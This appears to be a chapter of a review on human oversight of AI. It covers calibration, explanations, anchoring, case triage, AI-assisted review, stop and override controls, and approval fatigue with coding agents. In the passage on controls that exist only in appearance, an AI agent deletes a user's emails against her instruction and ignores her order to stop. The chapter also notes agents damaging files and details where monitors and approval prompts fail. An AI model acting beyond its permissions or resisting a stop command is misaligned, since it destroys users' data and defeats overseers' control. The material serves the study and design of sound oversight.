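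In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an AI judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, and its confidence scores separated its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well. The raw scores were poorly calibrated, which is common in neural networks, so the researchers corrected them with isotonic regression, a method that maps raw scores to the accuracy observed in a separate set of examples and keeps the scores in the same order. For each product, the researchers chose 50 reviews, eight of which the AI got wrong. Seven of the eight errors were among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence, so an overseer who checked only those 25 would have seen nearly all the errors, along with 18 right answers. The eighth error had a high score, which would have given her a reason to skip it.

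Such a correction works only while new cases resemble the old ones. If a hospital buys a different scanner, the tool may make more errors while its confidence scores stay as high as before. An accuracy figure for the whole system can become outdated in the same way, as the advertised 96 percent did in Schlicker and colleagues' trial with heart recordings.

The display can also change what a score means. For multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, Bansal and colleagues rescaled the scores of the AI's top two answers so that they added up to 100 percent. Under that rule, an AI that gives its top answer a probability of 40 percent and its second 20 percent would appear to be 67 percent confident in the first. The figure is correct as a comparison of the two answers, but a reader could easily mistake it for the chance that the AI is right.

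The system can show a set of possible answers instead of a score. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a method that builds sets containing the right answer with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. If the set has one answer, the system decides alone. Otherwise, a person must choose from the set, and for certain tasks this restriction made the joint decisions more accurate. But at 95 percent, up to one set in 20 may lack the right answer, and the person cannot correct those cases. The person also has no part in cases where the set has only one answer, even if that answer is wrong.

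### Why better accuracy does not prove better detection

In many early experiments, people who saw explanations made more accurate decisions than people without AI, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI alone would have done better still. In one of those studies, people detected fake hotel reviews 51 percent of the time on their own and 75 percent with the AI, which was right 87 percent of the time by itself. When the AI is that much better than the person, anything that makes people accept its answers more often also increases accuracy. A gain like the one Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) report in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* therefore does not by itself show that people caught more errors.

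In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians chest X-rays with correct diagnostic advice. Some of the X-rays also had a mark showing where the problem was. The marks raised the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency physicians by about 6 percent. Radiologists gained about 3 percent, which was not statistically significant. The result matters for hospitals where non-specialists read X-rays. But because all the advice was correct, following it more often could only help, and the experiment cannot show whether a mark in the wrong place would have alerted physicians to bad advice or misled them.

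Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person, to leave room for people to improve on it. They recruited 1,626 people for tasks using beer reviews, book reviews and law school questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews consisted of highlighted words or phrases. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the answer and the score reached 89 percent, and those who also saw highlights for the AI's answer reached 88 percent.

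That small difference combines two larger ones. Explanations of the AI's top answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and law school questions when it was wrong. Explanations written by a human expert did not significantly improve the results for reviews, so the quality of the explanations was probably not the main problem. The researchers also tested adaptive explanations, which gave reasons for the AI's top two answers when its confidence was low. People then agreed less with uncertain answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, because rejecting an answer helps only if the person can find a better one.

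The exception was book reviews, where explanations of the top answer raised people's accuracy by 5 percent in cases where the AI was wrong, compared with the score alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these errors for themselves and learned to rely on the AI less. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), an online experiment with 200 people, supports this interpretation. Explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong answers when the decision was easy, but the benefit disappeared as decisions became harder, and for the hardest ones explanations may have increased that reliance. Explanations are thus least likely to help overseers with the decisions where they most need help.

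*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,403 students and human resources employees judged whether 16 applicants met the criteria for a job. Three quarters of the advice they received was correct. In the three experiments on explanations, people were right 71 to 73 percent of the time without advice, 77 to 78 percent with correct advice, and 61 to 63 percent with wrong advice. Explanations did not significantly change how well people coped with wrong advice.

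The first explanation was a heat map that coloured the words in a résumé by their importance to the AI. Some participants found it overwhelming or complained of time pressure, so the researchers removed the one-minute limit, but accuracy still did not improve. They then replaced the heat map with a simple bar for each criterion, green if the applicant met it fully and red if not. If the AI rated an applicant with only green bars unsuitable, the error should have been obvious. The bars did not help people reject wrong advice either, and people who saw them became more confident in their decisions when the advice was wrong. Participants rated wrong advice lower on average but often followed it anyway, so some may have had doubts they did not act on.

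One reason people do not use explanations to check answers is that it takes effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that, because of this effort, people rarely analyse each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. The mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. An overseer with a hundred scans to read will study an explanation only if it saves her time, and she saves the most time by accepting the output.

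### Physicians who receive explanations from language models

The most detailed evidence on explanations from a language model comes from an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, in which 101 radiologists in the United States diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or more CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI. The others received output from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a step-by-step rationale for one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct the model's errors.

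Radiologists who saw the step-by-step rationale were right more often than those without AI (by 12 percentage points), those with a plain diagnosis (by 7) and those with a list (by 10). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps physicians judge whether the advice is sound, but the rates at which the radiologists followed right and wrong diagnoses only partly support this. The ranges in the table reflect whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

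| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first item) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists were far less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis when they saw the rationale than when they saw the list. Compared with the plain diagnosis, the rationale made almost no difference when the model was wrong, but it increased acceptance of right diagnoses. The model was also right more often when it wrote out its steps, so radiologists who saw the rationale had better advice to follow. A statistical analysis that accounted for the correctness of the model's output still favoured the rationale. But the rationale had no significant benefit when the analysis included only cases in which the model was right in all formats or wrong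 in all of them. The 30 percent figure also comes from just four patients, because the model got the other 16 right.

The poor results for the list are surprising, since doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make the list seem complete, so physicians stop looking for a sixth. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the first item was wrong, the right diagnosis was further down the list. Physicians may have paid so much attention to the order that they treated the top-ranked diagnosis as the answer. The lists also took effort to read, averaging 209 words, compared with 189 for the rationales and 55 for the patient descriptions.

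The effect of explanations also depends on the user's expertise. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study in which people without medical training judged whether moles were cancerous, while primary care clinicians had the harder task of choosing among possible skin diseases. Participants saw the AI's prediction with either a confidence level, similar images, a heat map or an explanation from a language model. The untrained participants became more accurate, mostly because they deferred to a good AI. They deferred most when a language model explained the prediction, found vague explanations more convincing, and were more confident in their wrong answers. The clinicians resisted wrong advice and did best with the prediction alone.

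Orson Xu, who led the study, believes that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and compare the AI's explanation with it, while untrained people use the explanation to form an opinion. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding about difficulty, because a case that is easy for a clinician can be impossible for a beginner. But the two groups in the skin study had different tasks, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, who averaged 14 years of medical experience, still followed wrong diagnoses in a quarter or more of cases.

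### Anchoring and judging first

Xu's account suggests that overseers should form their own opinion before they see the AI's answer. Otherwise they risk anchoring, the tendency of a first figure or answer to pull later judgments towards it. For example, a radiologist who has already read the AI's answer may notice mainly what fits it.

An AI's answer can influence a radiologist in two ways: it can change what she sees in the scan, and it can change how far she revises her opinion afterwards. Suppose that on her own she would put the chance of a bleed at 20 percent, and the tool puts it at 90 percent. If she combines the two figures and gives the tool's a weight of w, her final estimate is

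0.2 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.2 + 0.7w

This exceeds 50 percent when w is more than about 0.43. Suppose instead that she sees the tool's figure first, reads faint shadows as blood, and raises her own estimate to 40 percent. The final estimate is then 0.4 + 0.5w, which exceeds 50 percent when w is more than 0.2. Judging first keeps the tool's figure from influencing how she reads the scan, which makes it harder for a wrong output to change her mind. However, it does not limit the weight she gives the tool afterwards. Cecil and colleagues note that advice can pull people's decisions towards it even after they have made an initial choice.

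Judging first is one form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think about a case before they accept the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such procedures with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing another ingredient.

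The ordinary versions showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them added a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure. The cognitive forcing versions made participants choose before seeing the AI's answer, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. On questions the AI got wrong, people working without AI named the right ingredient in 49 percent of answers, compared with 27 percent with cognitive forcing and 8 percent with the ordinary versions. Forcing also reduced the share of answers that copied the AI's mistake from 64 to 48 percent.

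This was a clear improvement, though people still did much worse than they would have without the wrong advice. The three forcing procedures did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment did not show that judging first works better than the other two. Participants also found the forcing versions more complex. On the harder measure, which required choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement, only people who enjoy demanding thought benefited significantly when the AI was wrong.

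Cognitive forcing did not improve overall accuracy, which was 57 percent compared with 56 percent for the ordinary versions. The gain of 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong must therefore have come with a loss of about five points on the rest. The same trade-off would be worse where AI errors are rarer. If both effects carried over to a system with 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, forcing would correct about four more errors but turn about 49 right answers into wrong ones. That would be worthwhile only if each missed error did about 13 times as much harm as each new one, which is plausible for a missed haemorrhage but not for most routine decisions.

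### The heart-sound trial

The trial by Schlicker and colleagues tested judging first under harder conditions, with the AI's accuracy falling in steps from 90 percent to zero. Half of its 48 physicians recorded their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports that judging first did not improve performance. In the last ten recordings, the physicians who judged first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The AI was wrong on all ten, so these figures are also the shares of wrong outputs each group rejected.

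With about two dozen physicians in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and the 13-point gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm. But once the AI began to fail, the physicians' first diagnoses were more accurate than their final decisions, which shows that the problem arose when they revised their diagnoses. They had formed independent opinions, as intended, and then gave up some of the correct ones. In terms of the earlier formula, judging first protected their reading of the recordings but left too much weight on the AI.

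Several differences between the two experiments could explain why cognitive forcing helped in one and not in the other. One is that the errors in the meal task were easy to verify. Anyone who saw bread in the photograph could notice that it was missing from the AI's list. A heart murmur is much harder to confirm, and a physician who compared the mismatched sound and picture in the last ten recordings found a contradiction but no clear answer. Zhang and colleagues' results on difficulty would predict this difference.

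The AI's reputation may also have mattered. The simulated AI in the meal task was wrong on a quarter of the questions throughout, while the physicians began with a system that was right nine times out of ten, and they may have learned to doubt themselves because of its advertised accuracy. Judging first makes every disagreement explicit, so overseers who have learned to blame themselves for disagreements could get more practice in deferring, though this is speculative.

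The experiments also made different comparisons. Buçinca and colleagues combined three forcing procedures and compared them with explanations shown immediately, so their main result could be due to the delay or the button as much as to judging first. The skin study offers some support for judging first, since Zewe reports that people who saw an explanation before making their own diagnosis became more deferential. But less deference is useful only when the AI is wrong, and a physician who has already settled on a diagnosis may ignore good advice as well as bad. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions from diagnostic software improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards.

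The case for judging first is therefore strongest where overseers can judge well on their own and missed errors could cause serious harm. Reading head scans for bleeds may meet both conditions, and a hospital can check. If its software stores the radiologist's first reading with her final report, the hospital can count how often she abandoned a correct reading to match the tool's wrong answer, and how often the tool's answer led her to correct her own mistake.

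## AI assistance for reviewers and the choice of cases to review

Judging first helps only with cases that a person sees, and many AI systems produce far more output than people can check. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 online workers checked the facts in sentences from Google's Gemini models, each getting through about 25 sentences an hour. At that pace, checking a million sentences would take 40,000 hours, or a year's work for about 20 people.

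Radiologists still read every head scan, but they cannot give each one the attention a doubtful scan needs. According to a Stanford policy brief by Cheuy, Na and colleagues, radiology accounted for about 76 percent of the AI medical devices the US regulator had authorised by December 2025. Many of these tools run with little monitoring, so clinicians must work out alone which outputs to trust. An organisation therefore has to choose which outputs get close attention, and errors in the rest will usually go uncorrected.

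### Random samples and low-confidence cases

The simplest choice is a random sample. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs and a person checks 50 outputs at random. On average the sample contains one error, and there is a 35 percent chance that it contains none. Random checks correct few errors, but they are as likely to find errors the system made with high confidence as any others, so an organisation can use them to estimate how many errors its other methods miss.

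Most other methods rely on the AI's confidence. Jain and colleagues sampled their fact-checking model 50 times per sentence and used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. For the 280 of 1,918 sentences with a confidence of 62 percent or less, they replaced the AI's verdict with the majority verdict of human raters. The AI was right on 60.5 percent of these sentences and the raters on 71.3 percent, so overall accuracy rose from 87.7 to 89.3 percent. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences, which probably inflates the result a little.

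The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences. More than half of these, about 125, had confidence scores above the cut-off, so under this rule no person would have seen them. Even perfect reviewers of the 280 sentences below the cut-off could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5 percent.

Sending a case to a person also helps only if the person does better on it than the AI. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same approach on questions ranging from reading comprehension to spotting deceptive behaviour. Their best rule raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 percent, a difference the study was far too small to confirm. The AI answered 37.7 percent of the questions correctly where it was least confident, while human raters answered only 28.4 percent of them correctly, because these questions were hard for both. On the deception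 tasks, the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

A hospital can also use such scores to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, as Baruah and Rathore (2026) propose in *Translating Classifier Scores into Clinical Impact*. If the tool missed a bleed with high confidence, the scan would wait longer, but a radiologist would still read it.

### Alerts from other models

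An anomaly detector flags cases that look unlike the system's training data, such as scans from a new type of scanner. It misses errors on scans that look ordinary. Comparing the system's outputs with those of other models can reveal some of these errors.

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to detect bleeds and ran them alongside a commercial tool on 2,919 head scans. The tool was wrong on 592 scans, a far higher rate than in Stockholm. On 454 of those, at least one of the five models disagreed with it. If every disagreement had gone to a radiologist, she could have corrected up to 77 percent of the errors, but she would also have had to review 848 scans that the tool had read correctly.

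On the other 138 errors, all five models agreed with the tool. Most of these scans showed either a very subtle bleed or something that closely resembled one, so the same features probably caused the tool and the five models to make the same mistake. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong on about one scan in 12.

Fang and colleagues propose stricter rules for raising an alert. When the tool called a scan clear, their rule warned the radiologist only if all five models disagreed with it. Where 30 percent of scans showed a bleed, these warnings could improve accuracy by 3.4 percent, with false alarms on 1.1 percent of cases. Where 5 percent showed a bleed, close to the rate in Stockholm, they could improve accuracy by only 0.41 percent, with false alarms on 1.4 percent of cases. Accuracy would improve this much only if the radiologist corrected every error she was warned about.

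### Prediction sets

With the prediction sets that Sterz and colleagues describe, a case goes to a person when more than one answer remains plausible. Suppose a tool sorts bright spots on scans into bleeds, calcium deposits and tumours, and gives each diagnosis a probability. The hospital takes 19 past scans with known diagnoses. It scores each scan as one minus the probability the tool assigned to the true diagnosis, so a high score means that the tool was far off. It then ranks the scores from lowest to highest.

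If a new scan comes from the same mix of patients and scanners, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 possible places in that ranking. The score therefore has a 90 percent chance (18 in 20) of being no higher than the 18th score. Suppose the 18th score is 0.80. A set that includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20 percent (1 − 0.80) will then contain the true diagnosis about 90 percent of the time.

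| Scan | Bleed | Calcium | Tumour | Prediction set | Truth | Result |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 4% | 2% | Bleed | Bleed | The tool decides correctly |
| B | 45% | 40% | 15% | Bleed or calcium | Calcium | A radiologist chooses |
| C | 5% | 93% | 2% | Calcium | Bleed | The tool decides wrongly and nobody looks |

Confident errors like scan C can occur because the method's 90 percent guarantee holds only on average. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can offer the same guarantee for each individual case without assumptions about the data. If 5 percent of the patients were children, for example, the sets could contain the right diagnosis for only 60 percent of the children and still reach 90 percent across all patients.

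In a preregistered randomised trial, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) found that people were more accurate with conformal prediction sets than with fixed-size sets that were equally likely to contain the right answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that it is still unclear how these sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets with the judgments of several experts and reports that the usual check overestimates the sets' quality because it ignores unlikely diagnoses that they also include.

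### Candidate answers, subtasks and critiques

Once a case reaches a person, a second AI can help them judge it. Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of help on the questions where their AI was least confident. In one, raters saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the AI's. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right, but the 5.3-point rise on questions it had got wrong was not statistically significant. Raters also tended to focus on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right.

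The other kind of help split each question into parts. The AI answered the parts, passed those with a confidence below 80 percent to a person, and combined all the answers. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that needed a web search, but lowered it by about 42 points on graduate-level science questions. Each figure is based on a few dozen questions at most.

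Splitting made no difference on the deception tasks. The AI had divided the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the parts covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

A third option is a written critique, which points out possible flaws in an output. Shi and colleagues call the results of such methods mixed. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for bugs in code, helped individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. Jain and colleagues also mention a trade-off, since a critic that reports more real flaws may also report more that don't exist.

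In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers. According to Shi and colleagues, this helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge does not. Jain and colleagues showed raters one argument that a sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. These raters did no better or worse than raters without help, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong.

### The October 2026 study

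Shi and colleagues tested candidate answers and subtasks on 3,957 items from eight datasets, the largest known collection of its kind for AI safety. Raters judged, for example, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a task, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The 416 raters gave 35,613 judgments, with three per item without help, three with candidate answers and three with subtasks. In each condition, the most common of the three answers counted as the committee's answer.

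Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave raters up to three candidate answers with reasons. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence so that raters would not just take the first. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the subtasks. It stated the overall aim before it split the task, which addressed the problem with the gardening conversation. It completed the subtasks it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. It then split unresolved subtasks further or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

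Without help, the committees were right on 62.5 percent of items and Sonnet on 65.3 percent. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 percent of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5 percent. Picking the correct answer whenever only one of them was right would therefore have given 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0 percent. Researchers use the term human-AI complementarity for this possible gain from combining sources that make different errors. Gemini was slightly more accurate overall than the committees, yet the committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

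Both kinds of help barely changed overall accuracy but made raters much less likely to correct the AI. The table compares each kind of help with the errors of the model that supplied it.

| Help | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Change when the AI was right |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

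Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 items. Committees without help got about 500 of these right, but committees that saw its candidate answers got only about 280 right. Raters judging detailed plans for the household robot recognised 89.7 percent of the unsafe ones when they had no help, 81.2 percent with candidate answers and 84.9 percent with subtasks.

Sonnet's list of candidate answers often included the correct one. When it did but Sonnet preferred a wrong answer, raters who chose from the list picked the correct answer only 11 percent of the time on one deception dataset and 16 percent on the dataset of preferred replies. In one conversation, a chatbot gave an answer about eating disorders that presumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three raters who worked without help called this deceptive. Sonnet preferred the answer "no" but also listed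 the correct one, and two of the three raters who saw its list answered "no".

Splitting questions into subtasks often left raters little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already answered 96 percent of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its work. Splitting could also lead raters to a wrong answer when Gemini's own final answer was right. In one case, three raters had to identify a Danish film director from clues about birth years. They started from different facts that Gemini had filled in and arrived at three different wrong directors.

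Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on 120 questions about when laws or medical guidance call for treating groups differently. On the 58 of these held out for testing, accuracy rose from 37.9 percent to 69.0 percent with candidate answers and 72.4 percent with subtasks. But Sonnet alone scored 84.5 percent and Gemini 72.4 percent, so raters would have done at least as well by copying either model's answers. On factual questions that needed a web search, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. The assistant could not search the web, although the version of Sonnet that the researchers tested alone could.

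The comparisons between conditions are observational, because the researchers collected the data for each condition in a separate study and their records do not show that they assigned raters at random. For the robot tasks, only 11 people worked without help, while 21 saw candidate answers and 43 worked with subtasks, so a few unusually careful people could account for part of the difference. The researchers also tested candidate answers only with Sonnet and subtasks only with Gemini, so they cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the model. The size of the drop in corrections is therefore uncertain, but its direction agrees with the experiments in which explanations led people to accept wrong answers.

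### Choosing between the two answers

To realise the possible gain, an organisation needs a rule for when to use the person's answer. Shi and colleagues tried choosing the more confident source, using the person whenever the AI's confidence fell below a cut-off, and predicting from both confidence scores which source would be right. They tested these rules in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination afterwards, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better source alone.

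Some rules did help a little. Across all test items, choosing whichever was more confident, Sonnet or an unassisted committee, raised accuracy from 67.0 to 67.9 percent. Always choosing whichever was correct would have given 79.1 percent.

Confident errors explain part of the shortfall. On unsafe robot tasks, the rule kept 39 wrong answers from Sonnet that the committee would have corrected, because Sonnet had given the same answer all five times. One rule for Gemini always chose the AI, so it missed all 418 available corrections. The problem was worst in tasks about unsafe or deceptive behaviour, where a confidence rule and two versions of a rule based on the question's content all missed the same 59 percent of useful corrections. On the other datasets, the share missed by all three was only 3 to 4 percent.

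### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues had better results when they held back the AI's verdict. They compared nine kinds of help on the low-confidence sentences and found that only one significantly improved accuracy. It showed raters the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, and raised their accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 percent. Accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did not change significantly when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86 percent when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

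The researchers then used the AI's verdicts for high-confidence sentences and, for the rest, the majority verdicts of raters who saw this evidence. This combination reached 91.3 percent, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone and 89.3 percent for the AI combined with raters who had no help. Practice may explain part of the improvement from 89.3 to 91.3 percent, because the raters who saw evidence could include people from earlier rounds, while the 89.3 percent came from the first round.

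Practice also changed which help was useful. In a later round, more experienced raters without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3 percent. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Because the assistance experiments included only sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75 percent or less, they do not show whether evidence would help people catch errors the AI makes with high confidence. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this.

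An AI can also remove poor options and leave the final choice to a person. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a wildfire by choosing one burning tile after another. The AI scored each tile, and players could choose only tiles that scored close enough to the best one. A setting from zero to one controlled how close the scores had to be. Near zero, players were left with only the AI's first choice, and at one they could choose any burning tile.

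With this help, players did about 30 percent better than people playing alone and over 2 percent better than the AI. They could not have beaten the AI by carrying out its first choices, so their freedom to choose among the remaining options must have helped. But players could not restore an option that the AI had removed. In a hospital that used the same design, a radiologist could not report a bleed that the tool had ruled out.

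## The power to intervene, from stop buttons to AI agents

An overseer who detects an error can prevent harm only if she has a way to act on it. Gaube and colleagues name two preconditions, capability and feasibility. A capable overseer has permission to intervene, the skill to do it and a correct understanding of the situation. If several people share the task, they also need to know who should act. A trainee radiologist who lacks permission to change a report isn't capable of correcting it, however well she reads the scan. An intervention is feasible if it is available at that moment and addresses the risk without unacceptable drawbacks. Correcting the report isn't feasible while the hospital's network is down, even for a capable senior radiologist.

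### What each intervention needs

| Intervention | In the CT example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Switch the tool off | A control that works at once, and staff who can read scans without the tool |
| Override | Change "no findings" to "haemorrhage" | Permission to edit the report, skill in reading scans, and doctors who see the change in time |
| Undo | Recall a report that has gone out | A record of the earlier state, and time before anyone acts on the report |
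| Take manual control | Sort the queue of scans by hand | Up-to-date knowledge of the waiting patients, and practice in sorting them |
| Limit use | Stop using the tool for children | Authority over hospital policy, and evidence from many cases |
| Escalate | Report a run of errors to a safety officer | A named person who can act, and a safe way to work in the meantime |

In Gaube and colleagues' example, different people hold these powers. The radiologist corrects a single report, a governance committee restricts the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected diagnoses and informs the supplier. A radiologist who sees the tool fail on scans from a new machine can therefore correct the reports one at a time, but she depends on others to restrict or suspend the tool.

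Stopping a system also requires a safe state to fall back to. Without the CT tool, radiologists read the scans as they did before the hospital bought it. A drone whose motors stop in mid-air falls, and software that stops halfway through moving a database can leave the database unusable. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what happens after someone presses stop. For example, the drone might land, and the software might restore the old database. Manual control is often the most demanding fallback, because the person who takes over may have lost the skill through lack of practice.

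### Options that exist only in appearance

Some controls can't change the outcome, like the unconnected stop button that Sterz and colleagues describe. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts a case involving an AI agent, a system that can use software tools such as an email program. A safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instructions were only text for the model to interpret. She would have needed software outside the model to enforce her command, for example by cutting off the agent's access to the inbox.

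A working override is also useless if the time to use it is too short. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers decided whether to approve actions that an agent proposed. Those who saw only a short description took a median of 16 seconds. If the agent had been set to go ahead after ten seconds unless someone objected, most of them would still have been deciding.

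An approval can also be meaningless if the agent changes the action's details afterwards. Hossain and colleagues therefore tie each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient, and their software checks again if any of these change.

An organisation can look for such gaps with a drill. For example, a hospital could enter a wrong result for an invented patient into its test system, have a radiologist correct it, and see whether the correction reaches the screens that emergency doctors use.

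### Time to intervene and time to harm

An intervention comes in time if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to harm

Suppose an agent that is tidying a shared drive starts deleting the wrong folder, and the loss becomes permanent after 60 seconds. The overseer checks the agent's activity once a minute, so she takes 30 seconds on average to notice. Understanding the problem takes her 33 seconds, the median decision time for reviewers who saw a summary of an action's consequences in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Pressing stop takes another two seconds. The total averages 65 seconds, five seconds too late. She can prevent the loss only if she checks within the first 25 seconds, a chance of 25 in 60, or 42 percent.

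If she looked every 30 seconds, her chance of being in time would rise to 83 percent, but she would have little time for other work. If the drive kept deleted files for another 35 seconds, she would always be in time, and a recycle bin that keeps them for 30 days would remove the problem almost entirely. Delaying the harm is often easier than making a person faster. Because 33 seconds is the median, half of the reviewers' decisions took longer, and a design based on that figure would give many overseers too little time.

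When an agent must ask the overseer for permission before acting, she does not have to notice when to intervene, but she has to spend time on every request.

### Approving each action

The most informative prompts show a reviewer what will change. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line. Even a full description of the next action may not be enough. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. The agent copies individual invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the request with the earlier step and the original instruction.

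The volunteers in the experiment worked in four groups of 20, and each person judged six unsafe and six harmless actions.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
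| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Between the first and last rows, reviewers' sensitivity (d′) rises from about 1.3 to 1.8, while their criterion falls from about 0.75 to 0.19, so part of the improvement came from reviewers being more willing to refuse actions. The difference between the last two rows is uncertain, because the statistical results are consistent with no effect. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, both groups approved seven of 30. Half of the actions in the experiment were unsafe. Unsafe actions are rarer in ordinary work, so reviewers would probably miss a larger share of them.

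### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve routine requests one after another tend to stop reading them closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, an agent for writing and running software, approve 97 percent of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62 percent of users have at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

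As with the Durham police officers, frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of carelessness. In a more informative experiment from the same announcement, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

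The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting their own code. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative it compared them with. But the decline within sessions fits approval fatigue, and reports from real use describe the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command without its effect on the files.

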